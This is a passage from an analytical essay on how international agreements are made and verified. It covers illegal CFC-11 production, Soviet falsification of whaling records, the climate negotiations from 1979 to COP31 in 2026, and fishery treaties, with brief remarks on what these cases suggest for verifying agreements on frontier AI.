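The 2018 paper probably hastened the end of the cheating without being its only cause. China inspected factories in late 2018 and 2019 and announced tougher enforcement, though its inspectors found only small amounts of illegal production. But emissions of two related chemicals from the same region, including the carbon tetrachloride from which factories make CFC-11, had dropped one to two years before those of CFC-11 itself, so producers were probably already cutting back in 2017 and 2018. Chinese authorities had closed some illegal plants before the paper came out, and NOAA scientists had been presenting the puzzling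 slowdown at conferences since 2016.

Detection after five years was soon enough to avoid a long delay in the recovery of the ozone layer, provided that emissions stay down, but too late to stop most of the production. Air samples detect only the CFC-11 that has escaped, and most of the new CFC-11 probably went into insulating foam, where it will stay until the foam leaks or the building is demolished. Estimates of how much CFC-11 the illegal production added to the world's foam range from 90,000 to 725,000 tonnes, so the size of the violation is still largely unknown.

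### What the Soviet fleets did

Fifteen nations signed the whaling convention in Washington in December 1946, and it entered into force in November 1948. Under the convention, the International Whaling Commission set catch limits, seasons and minimum sizes, and protected some species entirely. Whalers had to report the species, sex, length and location of each catch to a statistical bureau. Ivashchenko and Clapham write in *Too Much Is Never Enough* that governments reported the infractions of their own fleets and had no procedure for reporting anyone else's.

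Ivashchenko and Clapham used declassified industry reports and interviews with former whalers to reconstruct what happened. They estimate that Soviet fleets killed 534,119 whales, of which 178,726 went unreported. Their figures for the Antarctic between 1946 and 1986 include:

| Species | Reported | Killed |
|---|---|---|
| Humpback | 2,710 | 48,721 |
| Southern right | 4 | 3,368 |
| Blue | 3,651 | 13,035 |
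| Sperm | 74,834 | 116,147 |
| Fin | 52,931 | 44,960 |

The Soviet Union reported more fin whales than it killed, for reasons that remain unclear. In two seasons, from 1959 to 1961, two of its fleets killed 25,000 humpbacks, and whaling stations in Australia and New Zealand had to close because so few were left.

Soviet whalers cheated to meet the state plan. Moscow set production targets without regard to how many whales there were. Crews that met them earned bonuses of 25 to 60 per cent of their salary, and each year's result tended to become the next year's target. Clapham and Ivashchenko, in *A Whale of a Deception*, recount that when a young biologist, Yuri Mikhalev, complained to the fisheries minister that there would be no whales left for their grandchildren, the minister replied, "Your grandchildren aren't the ones who can remove me from my job!"

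Each fleet kept two logbooks, a false one for the Commission and a true one for Moscow. The false data also misled the Commission about which whales to protect. Soviet ships in the North Pacific were killing undersized female sperm whales and reporting them as males. The Commission believed that whalers were taking too many males, so it lowered the minimum length from 11.6 to 9.2 metres to shift the hunt towards females, although females were the more depleted sex.

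### Suspicion without an accusation

Other whaling nations suspected the Soviets of cheating. Their crews saw Soviet ships hunting out of season, which the Soviets explained as training for harpooners. In 1962 the Soviet Union reported finding two numbered metal tags in a sperm whale and a fin whale, but the Commission's records showed that scientists had fired both tags into humpbacks. The Australian biologist Graeme Chittleborough published the best evidence in 1965. He calculated that humpbacks were dying faster than the known catches could explain and concluded, without naming a country, that somebody was killing large numbers illegally.

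Nobody raised the matter formally at the Commission. Norway kept quiet because it feared that the Soviet Union would withdraw and the agreement would collapse. Sidney Holt, one of three scientists who assessed the Antarctic stocks for the Commission in the early 1960s, found the Soviet data so erratic that his group mostly ignored them. The other governments do not seem to have guessed the scale of the killing.

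The Russian side itself disclosed the illegal Soviet whaling. *Soviet Illegal Whaling* (Ivashchenko, Clapham and Brownell, 2011) dates the disclosure to November 1993, when the Russian biologist Alexey Yablokov spoke at a conference on marine mammals. The introduction to Berzin's memoir, *The Truth About Soviet Whaling*, describes the speech as a national confession before 1,500 scientists. The secret logbooks later made it possible to correct the catch records.

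### Why observers took until 1972

In 1954, Norway first proposed putting international observers on whaling ships. The idea reached the Commission's agenda in 1957, but talks stalled two years later because Norway and the Netherlands had left the convention in a dispute over national quotas. The Soviet Union then refused to discuss observers until every whaling country had rejoined. After the five Antarctic whaling nations agreed on their shares in 1962, the Soviet Union wanted to wait until all five had ratified the deal. It also asked that observers on Soviet ships come only from communist countries.

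The five governments signed an observer treaty in London in October 1963. Under the *Agreement Concerning An International Observer Scheme for Factory Ships*, an observer had the rank of a senior officer, could inspect all records and check the species, size, sex and number of whales, and could report serious infractions to the Commission at once. Observers could not interfere with the hunt. The treaty would enter into force only when all five signatories had accepted it, so any one of them could block it. The Soviet Union then demanded a larger quota before it would accept, and Japan refused to discuss quotas until the parties had settled the observer rules and the next season's catch limit. The agreement expired after the 1965–66 season, before any observer had gone to sea under it. In a second round of talks, a dispute over whether to include land stations and then the Commission's slow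 amendment procedure caused further delay. The parties accepted a scheme in 1971, and it began in 1972.

Soviet officials knew that their fleets were breaking the rules. A secret fleet report from the early 1960s cites a figure given at a meeting in Moscow, that 60 per cent of the whales Soviet fleets killed in the Antarctic were taken in breach of the rules. Japan was also an obstacle. It often helped the Soviet Union to stall, and Japanese coastal whalers were falsifying their own records.

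The mass illegal catches stopped once observers were aboard, but some cheating continued. The Soviet and Japanese fleets carried observers from each other's countries, and at least some of the Japanese observers went along with illegal catches at a time when Japan was buying Soviet whale meat. Hakai Magazine's *Industrial Whaling of the 20th Century Was Worse Than We Thought* reports that the Soviets illegally killed at least 17 blue whales in the observer scheme's first year. Catcher boats radioed ahead so the factory ship's crew could distract the observer for the half hour it took to cut up the carcass.

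### Why one violation was visible from outside

| | CFC-11 | Soviet whaling |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating begins | about 2013 | 1948 |
| First published evidence | 2018 | 1965, naming no country |
| Evidence of where or who | 2019 | 1993 |
| Cheating mostly ends | by 2019 | 1972 |

CFC-11 spreads through the whole atmosphere and stays there for decades, so air samples collected in Hawaii can reveal production in China, and collecting them doesn't require China's permission. Soviet whaling was harder to detect. It took place long before satellites could track fishing vessels, and a factory ship could turn a whale into oil and meat within an hour on the open ocean, seen only by people who worked for the fleet.

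Scientists also knew what the CFC-11 record should look like, because legal production was zero and the gas breaks down at a fairly steady rate. Whale numbers were much less certain, and the estimates depended heavily on catch data from the whalers themselves. Still, Chittleborough and Montzka reasoned in much the same way. Both compared changes in a stock with what governments had reported, and found a gap. Chittleborough reached his conclusion in 1965, yet the large catches went on for seven more years, so detection only partly explains the difference in outcome.

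Who was cheating probably explains the rest. The CFC-11 producers seem to have been firms breaking Chinese law, and the Chinese government could close them down. In the Soviet case the government itself was cheating, and the other whaling nations feared losing it as a member more than they feared losing the whales. Outside measurement might therefore work less well against a state that cheats as policy. The CFC-11 episode does not test that.

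### Delayed agreement or weak compliance?

Governments adopted both treaties without waiting for good verification. Negotiators finished the Montreal Protocol in under ten months without creating an inspectorate, and the whaling convention entered into force less than two years after signature with only national reports to verify compliance. Leaving verification out may even have made agreement easier, because a government can easily support strict limits that it does not intend to keep. In 1955, for example, the Soviet delegation backed a cut in the Antarctic catch limit and criticised seven countries for objecting to it.

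Distrust of the Soviets must still have made lower catch limits harder to accept. In 1959 a Japanese scientist mentioned an opinion, which he did not share, that it was better to catch as many whales as possible than to leave them to the Soviet fleet. In 1960 Norwegian whalers complained that the Soviets favoured strict rules because the rules bound only their competitors. But the recorded disputes over limits were mostly about other things. Dutch scientists denied for years that stocks were falling, and the Netherlands held up the division of the catch over a few dozen units out of 15,000. So for these two treaties, weak verification caused harm mainly after they were signed.

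However, these cases, like the datasets on the length of negotiations, leave out failed treaties, including any that governments refused to sign because they could not check each other's compliance. Governments are more likely to refuse for this reason when another party's cheating could quickly endanger them, as in arms control, than when it would mean fewer whales or a slower recovery of the ozone layer.

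The observer scheme shows another problem with leaving verification for later. When governments tried to add it, the countries that were cheating were already members with a say over the new rules, and they used that say to delay the scheme for years. Scientists could sample the air for CFC-11 without a vote by member governments.

### Limits on things that outsiders can measure

One remedy is to write the treaty around something that every party can measure for itself. In *From Particles to Policy*, Yahav, Spector and colleagues (2026) argue for this approach to solar geoengineering, which would cool the Earth by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. People care most about how this would change their local weather, but attributing a failed monsoon to the particles requires many steps of disputed modelling. Yahav and colleagues would instead limit the particle layer's cooling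 effect, which any state with suitable instruments could estimate independently. Three of the four authors work for Stardust Labs, which is developing such particles, so they have an interest in showing that governments could manage their use.

The Montreal Protocol has been cited as a precedent for an agreement on frontier AI, but it is only a partial one. It limits the production and consumption of CFCs, which outsiders cannot measure. Luckily, most CFCs eventually reach the air, where outsiders can measure them. Whaling shows why it matters who does the measuring. The International Whaling Commission set its limits in "blue whale units", one of which equalled one blue whale, two fin whales, two and a half humpbacks or six sei whales. Anyone on deck could count the whales, but for 24 years only the fleet's own people were there to do it.

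Negotiators on other subjects, including AI, may have to choose a cruder limit because it is easier to check. The whaling nations tried this in 1958, after the Soviet Union announced four new Antarctic fleets. They offered it 20 per cent of the catch if it added no more than three fleets there in seven years. The Soviet Union kept its promise about fleets, which other whalers could count. It added three in the Antarctic and sent two others to the North Pacific. But it broke its promise about the catch, as those Antarctic fleets took almost 34 per cent in the 1962–63 season.

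## Climate: from the first warnings to the Paris Agreement and after

The World Meteorological Organization held the first World Climate Conference in Geneva in February 1979. The first binding limits on greenhouse gases took effect 26 years later, in February 2005, under the Kyoto Protocol. The equivalent wait for ozone was 14½ years, from Molina and Rowland's paper to the Montreal Protocol's entry into force. Neither of the two largest emitters had to meet the Kyoto limits, because the United States did not ratify the treaty and China, as a developing country, had no limits under it.

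| Stage | Dates | Time taken |
|---|---|---|
| First conference to the start of treaty talks | February 1979 to February 1991 | 12 years |
| Talks on the framework convention | February 1991 to May 1992 | 1 year 3 months |
| Framework convention to the start of protocol talks | May 1992 to April 1995 | 2 years 11 months |
| Talks on the Kyoto Protocol | April 1995 to December 1997 | 2 years 8 months |
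| Kyoto Protocol, adoption to entry into force | December 1997 to February 2005 | 7 years 2 months |
| Talks on the Paris Agreement | December 2011 to December 2015 | 4 years |
| Paris Agreement, adoption to entry into force | December 2015 to November 2016 | under 11 months |

Negotiators spent only about four of the 26 years bargaining over the convention and the Kyoto Protocol. Twelve of the other years passed before talks began, and seven more passed before the completed protocol entered into force.

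### From scientists' meetings to a framework convention

The Geneva conference, mainly a gathering of experts, ended with an appeal to governments to foresee and prevent harmful man-made changes in climate. The same year, a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C, give or take 1.5°C.

In October 1985, scientists at a conference in Villach, Austria, reached the finding that got governments involved. Most earlier forecasts had considered only carbon dioxide. The scientists added methane, CFCs and other gases, and found that these together might cause about as much warming as carbon dioxide. Greenhouse gases could therefore reach the equivalent of doubled carbon dioxide as early as the 2030s, decades sooner than people had assumed. The scientists recommended that governments start to consider a global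 convention.

In 1988 the World Meteorological Organization and UNEP set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews the published science every few years. Governments approve the summary of each report line by line, which makes the summaries cautious but hard for governments to disown. In June 1988 some 300 scientists and officials met in Toronto and called for a 20 per cent cut in carbon dioxide emissions by 2005, but the treaty included no such target.

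Formal talks opened in February 1991, and governments adopted the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change fifteen months later, less than half the time they had needed for the Vienna Convention on ozone. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *UN Climate Talks*, the convention aims to prevent "dangerous" human interference in the climate system. The European Community wanted industrialised countries to promise to return their emissions to 1990 levels by 2000. The United States refused, so the convention states this only as an aim. The US Senate approved the convention within five months of its adoption, on the understanding that any later treaty with binding targets would come back for a separate vote. The talks were quick and the vote was easy in good part because the convention set no binding limits on emissions.

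### Kyoto and the 55 per cent rule

At their first conference, in Berlin in 1995, the parties agreed to negotiate binding targets for industrialised countries only. In July 1997, five months before the final session, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 that the United States should not sign such a treaty unless developing countries took on commitments in the same period. The Clinton administration signed the treaty anyway and never asked the Senate to approve it.

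The Kyoto Protocol required industrialised countries to bring their emissions about 5 per cent below 1990 levels, on average, between 2008 and 2012. It would enter into force 90 days after at least 55 parties to the convention had ratified it, including industrialised countries that together accounted for at least 55 per cent of all industrialised countries' carbon dioxide emissions in 1990.

President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in March 2001. The United States had produced 36.1 per cent of the group's 1990 emissions, leaving 63.9 per cent among the other members. Russia had produced 17.4 per cent. Without Russia as well, the total could reach only 46.5 per cent, too little for the treaty to take effect, so Russia could now block it on its own.

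Russia could easily meet its Kyoto target of keeping emissions at their 1990 level. Its industry had collapsed along with the Soviet Union, and its emissions were already about a third lower. It even stood to earn money by selling its unused allowance. Yet it didn't ratify the protocol until November 2004, after the other parties had granted it extra credit for its forests and the European Union had agreed to support its entry into the World Trade Organization. Cost can hardly explain this delay. The entry-into-force rule had given Russia bargaining power, and it withheld ratification to win concessions.

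The Montreal Protocol had an even higher threshold, but it caused no such delay because the largest user of CFCs wanted the treaty. A high threshold does no harm when the big emitters are willing to join, but as soon as one drops out, the others can block the treaty.

All 36 countries that took part fully in the first period complied with their limits, nine of them by buying credits from abroad. The collapse of eastern European industry and the financial crisis of 2008 made this easier. World emissions still kept rising. The parties adopted a second round of limits in 2012, which entered into force on 31 December 2020, the last day of the period they covered.

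### Copenhagen and the quarrel over outside checks

Governments had set the Copenhagen summit of December 2009 as the deadline for agreeing on a successor to the Kyoto Protocol that would include the United States and the large developing countries. President Obama arrived in a weak negotiating position. The House of Representatives had passed a climate bill by seven votes, but the Senate had not voted on it and never did.

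One of the most bitter disputes was over verification. Under Kyoto, teams of foreign experts reviewed the emissions reports of industrialised countries. The United States wanted outside checks on China's cuts too, and Secretary of State Hillary Clinton made American support for a fund of $100 billion a year conditional on such transparency. China replied that it would pay for its own cuts and that foreign inspection of them would infringe its sovereignty. Leaders settled the dispute on the last day by agreeing that developing countries would report every two years and that their reports would be open to "international consultations and analysis" under guidelines that respected national sovereignty.

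Lee Branstetter and William Pizer, two economists who had helped make American policy, later wrote an account of the climate talks. In a comment on it, the economist Alex Bowen observes that their experience led them to praise creative ambiguity in negotiations. The Copenhagen phrase is a fair example, because it let Washington claim that it had won outside checks and Beijing claim that it had refused them. A year later in Cancún, all the parties except Bolivia accepted the phrase.

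Verification does not explain much of the delay. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Brazil and South Africa settled the Copenhagen Accord among themselves, but it did not become a formal decision because a handful of governments, including Bolivia, Sudan and Venezuela, objected to its content and to the way the large countries had written it. In November 2015, a month before the Paris summit, it emerged from new Chinese statistics that China had been burning up to 17 per cent more coal than it had disclosed. The talks went ahead without a crisis. Each country was going to choose its own target, so an error in one country's figures did the others little harm in the negotiations.

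### Why Paris took effect in under eleven months

Governments adopted the Paris Agreement on 12 December 2015, and it entered into force on 4 November 2016. Like Kyoto, it needed ratification by at least 55 parties accounting for at least 55 per cent of emissions to enter into force, but the Paris percentage was of global greenhouse gas emissions. China accounted for about 20 per cent and the United States for about 18. Even if both had stayed out, the remaining countries would have accounted for about 62 per cent, so no government had the veto that Russia had held over Kyoto.

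Under the Paris Agreement, each country must submit a pledge, called a nationally determined contribution, and renew it every five years, but it decides what to pledge and has no legal duty to achieve it. The American negotiators needed the targets to be non-binding so that Obama could accept the agreement without the Senate. On the final day they found that the text said rich countries "shall" adopt economy-wide targets, and the conference changed the word to "should" as a technical correction.

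The Paris Agreement does not count as a fast agreement by the measure that suited the ozone case, the date of the first binding limits, because it contains no such limits. Governments ratified it quickly in part because it committed them to so little.

Cooperation between the United States and China also helped. In Beijing in November 2014, Presidents Obama and Xi Jinping jointly announced their targets. The United States would cut emissions by 26 to 28 per cent below the 2005 level by 2025, and China's carbon dioxide emissions would peak around 2030. China had never before named a peak year, and the announcement weakened the argument behind the Senate's 1997 vote, that America would be acting while its main competitor did nothing. On 3 September 2016 both countries joined the Paris Agreement, contributing 38 of the 55 percentage points of global emissions needed for it to take effect. India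 joined a month later and the European Union three days after that.

Each country also had its own reasons to act. Smog had become a political problem in Chinese cities, and Obama had already proposed limits on power plants. The joint announcement probably changed the timing and made other countries more confident. The American election also hurried governments, because Donald Trump had promised to leave the agreement. A party could not give notice of withdrawal until the agreement had been in force for three years, and the notice took effect a year later. The agreement entered into force four days before the vote, which kept the United States in until November 2020.

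Climate cooperation between the United States and China did not last. China suspended climate talks in August 2022 after the speaker of the US House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two governments issued another joint statement in November 2023, but the second Trump administration then withdrew from climate cooperation.

### IPCC confidence and political decisions

If scientific uncertainty had been the main obstacle, agreement should have become easier as the IPCC grew more certain that people were causing the warming. Its statements on that question provide a rough test.

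| IPCC report | Statement on human influence | Political decisions that followed |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | Unequivocal detection "not likely for a decade or more" | Framework convention, 1992 |
| 1995 | "Discernible human influence" on climate | Kyoto, 1997 |
| 2001 | Most recent warming "likely" due to greenhouse gases (at least 66 per cent) | United States rejects Kyoto, 2001 |
| 2007 | "Very likely" (over 90 per cent) | Copenhagen fails, 2009 |
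| 2013 | Human influence "extremely likely" the main cause (at least 95 per cent) | Paris, 2015 |
| 2021 | "Unequivocal" that humans have caused warming | United States leaves Paris, 2026 |

Scientific confidence rose with every IPCC report, while governments' decisions went back and forth. Governments adopted the convention and the only binding limits when the evidence was weakest. Bush rejected the Kyoto limits two months after the IPCC had strengthened its wording, citing incomplete science, the cost, and the exemption of China and India. He then asked the National Academy of Sciences for its opinion, and in June 2001 it broadly endorsed the IPCC's findings. His policy on Kyoto did not change, which suggests that scientific uncertainty was not the deciding factor.

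The Global Climate Coalition, an American lobby of oil, coal and car companies, campaigned through the 1990s on the claim that the science was unsettled. It kept making this claim after its own technical advisers told it in 1995 that the greenhouse effect was well established.

The table has only six rows, and the IPCC's wording concerns the cause of the warming, not its eventual size. Estimates of the size hardly improved for decades. In 2013 the IPCC gave a range of 1.5 to 4.5°C for a doubling of carbon dioxide, the same as the American panel's in 1979, and it narrowed the range only in 2021. So governments reached every one of these agreements without a much better idea of how bad the problem would be. They also didn't know exactly where any danger threshold lay. That kind of uncertainty has its own effects, which economists have studied in experiments.

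Uncertainty better explains the twelve years before the talks. The Villach conference changed the forecast, and within six years governments were negotiating. After that, evidence seems to have had less and less effect. *Notes from the other existential risk*, by a writer who has spent most of a career on climate, describes years of making better graphs in the hope that people who had the facts would pressure governments. The writer thinks this was a mistake, and adds that disasters such as Hurricane Sandy in 2012 and the Pakistani floods of 2022 did not produce change in proportion to the problem either.

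### Rich countries, poor countries and the consensus rule

The framework convention divides the world into industrialised countries, which should act first, and developing ones. This was easy to defend in 1992, when the industrialised group produced about two thirds of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels. But the list of industrialised countries hardly changed afterwards. China overtook the United States as the largest emitter around 2006 but remained in the developing group, alongside much poorer countries such as Chad. Negotiators spent much of the period between Berlin and Paris arguing over whether to keep the division, and the Paris Agreement largely replaced it with a system in which every country makes a pledge.

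Developing countries had a serious case. They had caused little of the warming, their emissions per person were low, and cutting them would cost money they needed for other things. The quarrel was therefore about side payments as well as free riding. The sums are also far larger than they were for ozone. At Copenhagen, rich countries promised $100 billion a year from 2020, and by the OECD's count they met that promise two years late. In 2024 they promised $300 billion a year by 2035, and India's delegate protested that the chair had declared the decision adopted before India could speak.

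That protest was possible because the climate talks have no agreed voting rule. The draft rules of procedure would have allowed a two-thirds vote as a last resort, but Saudi Arabia and other oil exporters objected, so the parties have applied the rest of the draft since 1995 and decided matters of substance by consensus. No text defines consensus. In Cancún in 2010 the Mexican chair overruled Bolivia, saying that consensus did not mean unanimity. In Doha two years later the chair ignored Russia, which responded by blocking one negotiating body's work for two weeks in 2013 until the others agreed to discuss how decisions are made. Mexico and Papua New Guinea proposed in 2011 that three quarters of the parties should be able to decide when consensus failed, but that proposal is still pending.

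A government that holds out in the climate talks knows that it probably cannot be outvoted, whereas under the Montreal Protocol it could be. The consensus rule's effect on speed is hard to isolate, since governments adopted both Kyoto and Paris under it and Kyoto's long delay came after adoption. The rule seems to have affected the content of the texts more. The parties did not mention a transition away from fossil fuels in a summit decision until 2023, at their twenty-eighth conference.

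### The dispute over free riding

Most economists and many political scientists would explain the whole record more simply, by saying that every country wants the others to cut emissions. Keohane and Victor (2016), in *Cooperation and discord in global climate policy*, point out that states provide global public goods most easily when one dominant country or a small group takes the lead. No such group can readily solve the climate problem, since even China and the United States together produced only about a third of net emissions. Economic models of treaties with many members give similarly pessimistic results.

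Michaël Aklin and Matto Mildenberger challenged this view in *Prisoners of the Wrong Dilemma* (2020). They argued that climate policy depends mainly on conflict within each country between those who would lose from it, such as coal companies and their workers, and those who would gain. They found that governments adopt climate policies regardless of what other countries do and of whether a treaty restrains free riding. For example, the European Union stayed in Kyoto when the United States abandoned it, and opened its carbon market in 2005.

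In *Comment*, Kennard and Schnakenberg (2023) replied that this evidence could not settle the matter. Aklin and Mildenberger had assumed that a theory of free riding predicts that countries will match each other's efforts and that they will do nothing without a treaty. Kennard and Schnakenberg argued that standard models predict neither.

A model in Schmidt, Drupp and colleagues (2022), *Testing the free-rider hypothesis in climate policy*, helps to show why. Each person in country *i* receives a benefit *b*(*A*), which depends on the world's total cuts *A*, and bears a cost *c*(*aᵢ*), which depends on the country's own cuts per head. A government that cares only about its own *Pᵢ* people keeps cutting until

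*Pᵢ* × *b′*(*A*) = *c′*(*aᵢ*)

The left side is what one more tonne of cuts is worth to the country's whole population, and the right side is what that tonne costs. Because the left side is above zero, even a perfect free rider makes some cuts without a treaty, as long as the first ones are cheap enough. Nor does a free rider necessarily match other countries' cuts. It does less in response to them if each further tonne is worth less once others have cut a lot, and ignores them if each tonne is always worth the same, as in the two-country example in the first section. Governments that act "regardless of what other countries do" may therefore still be free riding.

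Aklin and Mildenberger (2023) stood by their position in *The Persistent Absence of Empirical Evidence for Free-Riding in Global Climate Politics*. Kennard and Schnakenberg seem to be right about the logic, but their reply defends the free-riding theory against one test without providing evidence for it.

Schmidt and colleagues used the equation to derive a testable prediction that self-interested governments will set carbon prices in proportion to their populations. If a tonne of carbon dioxide does $100 of damage, spread evenly over the world's people, the United States, with about 4 per cent of them, would charge $4, and Sweden, with about 0.13 per cent, would charge 13 cents. A government that cared about everyone would charge the full $100 whatever its population. In reality, Sweden taxes carbon at more than $100 a tonne and the United States has no national carbon price. Using data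 for 2020, Schmidt and colleagues found no sign that more populous countries had higher carbon prices, even after allowing for income, expected damages and other differences.

This is better evidence against free riding, though it has weaknesses. Carbon prices are only one kind of climate policy, and America has relied more on subsidies and regulation. Many of the small countries with high prices belong to the European Union, which sets a common price for power stations and heavy industry. Their prices may be high because cooperation within the bloc overcame a temptation to free ride.

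Melnick (2025), in *Learning and Free-Riding in International Climate Policymaking*, analysed national climate laws from 1990 to 2024 and found that countries passed more of them after years in which other countries had passed many. Melnick also compared the months before and after two American elections. If governments treat each other's efforts as substitutes for their own, they should have legislated more after Trump's victory in 2016, to make up for America, and less after Biden's in 2020. After Trump's victory they legislated slightly less, though the change could easily have been chance. After Biden's, the probability that a country would pass a climate law in a given month was about 7 percentage points higher, compared with an average of 12 per cent. Melnick's explanation is that governments learn from each other whether green policies are worthwhile.

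The 2020 result calls for some caution. The comparison uses about four years of data on either side of the election, and new pledges under Paris were due around the same time, which gave countries another reason to legislate. Melnick treats the correlations as a check on the theory's assumptions, not as proof of cause. The test is also evidence only against the version of free riding in which one country's cuts make the next country's cuts less valuable.

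The pledges also show no obvious free riding on the United States. *Does the World Free Ride on US Pledges* estimates that all other countries together have pledged cuts 2.5 to 10.8 times as large as the American ones, depending on the year. But the rest of the world also emits several times as much as the United States, and nobody knows what other countries would have pledged if the United States had pledged nothing.

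Experts involved in climate policy mostly blame domestic opposition. In a survey by Ulrike Kornek and others, cited by Schmidt and colleagues, experts from the UN climate convention and the IPCC generally rated opposition from special interests, such as emission-intensive industries, as the most important obstacle. They called free riding very important less often than most of the other options. Tingley and Tomz (2013), in *Conditional Cooperation and Climate Change*, found little public enthusiasm in 26 countries for cutting emissions only if other countries did the same, although many people supported sanctions against polluters. In *Focus Less on Collective Action, More on Delayed Benefits and Concentrated Opponents*, Parson adds that even a single world government would face another problem, because the costs of cutting emissions come now and fall on organised industries, while the benefits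 come decades later.

Better evidence would come from cases in which either domestic politics or other countries' behaviour changes, but not both. If a government changes its policy after its coal industry has shrunk, while other countries do not change theirs, domestic conflict is the more likely explanation. If it acts only after a rival has promised to act, and its cabinet papers give that as the reason, free riding is more likely. The European Union's charge on carbon-intensive imports, which began to apply in full in 2026, offers a partial test. Exporting countries can reduce the charge by pricing carbon themselves, and Türkiye passed a law for its own carbon market in 2025. But this response fits both explanations, because the charge penalises free riding and also turns exporters at home into supporters of a carbon price.

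Domestic politics looks like a more important cause of the timing of climate agreements than free riding. The temptation to free ride changes little from year to year, so it cannot explain why American policy has reversed with nearly every change of party in the White House since 2001. Those reversals can be explained by the balance of interests in Washington. Free riding may still explain why even willing governments pledge much less than the problem requires.

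### The regime in late 2026

President Trump ordered a second withdrawal from Paris on his first day back in office in January 2025. The three-year waiting period had expired, so this time the United States had to give only one year's notice. The exit took effect on 27 January 2026, and a separate exit from the framework convention is due in 2027, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Democrats Press for Paris Agreement Return at COP31* (2026). Leaving the convention may be harder to reverse. A later president could rejoin Paris by signature, as Biden did in 2021, but only if the United States were a party to the convention, and lawyers disagree about whether the Senate's 1992 approval of the convention would still be valid.

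The parties' thirty-first annual conference, COP31, opened in Antalya, Turkey, in November 2026. The United States sent no delegation for the second year running, while 197 other nations attended (Gelles and Friedman, *The U.S. Quit Global Climate Talks*, 2026). Attending a summit requires little of a country, so the turnout is weak evidence of whether the others will keep cutting emissions without the United States. In *COP31 and the U.S. Retreat from Global Climate Leadership*, Nevitt (2026) expected observers to judge the meeting mainly by who filled the gap left by the American absence.

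COP31 ended two days late, on 22 November, without an overall political declaration. Delegates agreed on 36 agenda items, including climate finance, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *COP31 reaches agreement on 36 issues despite final pact deadlock*. The declaration, called the Antalya Pact, failed over a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the European Union, which threatened to walk out unless the text included the reference. They say the EU claimed the support of 130 countries, but more than 100 developing countries did not agree. They write for the Third World Network, a campaign group that often criticizes rich countries' positions. *COP31 Ends Chaotically as Rich Nations Torpedo Climate Finance*, from the Union of Concerned Scientists, another campaign group, blames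 wealthy governments for withholding money and oil-producing states for opposing the transition. Chatterjee and Kung also report that the parties could not agree on the agenda item about how they make decisions, which moved automatically to next year's agenda.

World greenhouse gas emissions were 58.4 billion tonnes in 2025, about the same as in 2024. They grew by an average of 1.7 per cent a year from 1990 to 2015 and by 0.8 per cent a year since 2016, according to Carbon Brief's *UNEP* (2026), a summary of the UN's annual comparison of emissions with targets. Tạp chí Môi trường's *New climate pledges only slightly lower dangerous global warming projections* reports that forecasters at the time of the Paris summit expected 3 to 3.5°C of warming this century. The UN now estimates 2.8°C under current policies.

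The Paris Agreement probably contributed to the improvement, but it is difficult to say how much. Solar and wind power have spread faster than the most optimistic forecasts of 2015 predicted. They became cheap largely because of German subsidies and Chinese manufacturing, both well under way before the agreement.

The Paris Agreement set a goal of keeping warming well below 2°C, and preferably to 1.5°C. If governments carry out their pledges, warming is estimated to reach 2.6°C. That estimate is 0.3°C higher than a year earlier, partly because the United States has abandoned its pledge, as Harlan explained in *U.S. Is an Outlier Among Rich Nations in Slowing Climate Progress* (2026). The UN's report compares the pledges with the cuts needed to return to 1.5°C by the end of the century.

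| Cut from the 2025 level | Needed | Pledged |
|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 18 per cent | 5–8 per cent |
| By 2035 | 45 per cent | 11–15 per cent |

According to the UN text reposted in Desdemona Despair's *UN Emissions Gap Report* (2026), the emissions gap in 2035 would be 16 billion tonnes a year, more than a quarter of present emissions. Warming can no longer be kept below 1.5°C. Even if governments made all the necessary cuts, it would peak at about 1.7 to 1.8°C around mid-century, some seventy years after the first World Climate Conference.

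## Fisheries: three slow agreements and two quick ones

Governments have been bargaining over fish for longer than over the ozone layer or the climate, and some agreements have taken much longer than others. Governments needed more than twenty years to agree on a partial ban on fishing subsidies, but only three to agree on a treaty for a pollock fishery in the Bering Sea.

| Agreement | Talks | Adoption to entry into force |
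|---|---|---|
| UN Convention on the Law of the Sea | December 1973 to April 1982: 8 years 5 months | to November 1994: 12 years 7 months |
| UN Fish Stocks Agreement | April 1993 to August 1995: 2 years 4 months | to December 2001: 6 years 4 months |
| WTO Agreement on Fisheries Subsidies | November 2001 to June 2022: 20 years 7 months | to September 2025: 3 years 3 months |
| Central Bering Sea pollock convention | February 1991 to February 1994: 3 years | to December 1995: 1 year 10 months |
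| Central Arctic Ocean agreement | June 2010 to November 2017: 7 years 5 months | to June 2021: 3 years 7 months |

The Arctic agreement counts as quick, although it looks slow in this table, because the talks among all ten parties lasted only two years and governments finished them before anyone had fished there commercially.

### Why fleets overfish a shared stock

Suppose the fleets of countries A and B share a stock of 100 tonnes, and whatever they leave in the water grows by half before the next season. If both wait, they split 150 tonnes and get 75 each. If both fish now, they split 100 tonnes and get 50 each, so both do better if both wait. But if B waits, A can take all 100 tonnes by fishing now, and if B fishes now, A gets nothing by waiting. A therefore does better by fishing now whatever B does, and the same is true for B.

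More fleets make the problem worse. A tonne of fish left in the water becomes 1.5 tonnes next year, but each fleet can expect to catch only its share of that, which is 0.75 tonnes with two equal fleets and 0.15 tonnes with ten. A fleet that catches the tonne now keeps all of it, so only a sole owner, who would get the full 1.5 tonnes next year, gains by waiting.

Fleets rarely catch the last fish, because fish cost more to catch as the stock shrinks. Suppose a tonne sells for $1,000 and costs $500 to catch when the stock is full, and that the cost doubles whenever the stock halves. Boats stop making money once half the fish are gone. If the government pays $250 a tonne towards their fuel, they can carry on until a tonne costs $1,250 to catch, which happens when 40 per cent of the fish remain. Because subsidies let boats deplete the stock further, governments ended up negotiating over subsidies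 as well as catches.

### The Law of the Sea and the 200-mile zones

For some three hundred years, states controlled only a narrow belt of water along their coasts, and anyone could fish beyond it. According to a historical review by the United Nations (1998), coastal states began to press for wider zones in the mid-twentieth century, partly because long-distance fleets were depleting the fish off their shores. They gained exclusive economic zones, which reach 200 nautical miles (370 kilometres) out to sea. Each coastal state decides who may fish in its zone and how much. About nine tenths of the world's sea catch came from waters this close to land, so the zones put many shared stocks under one state's control.

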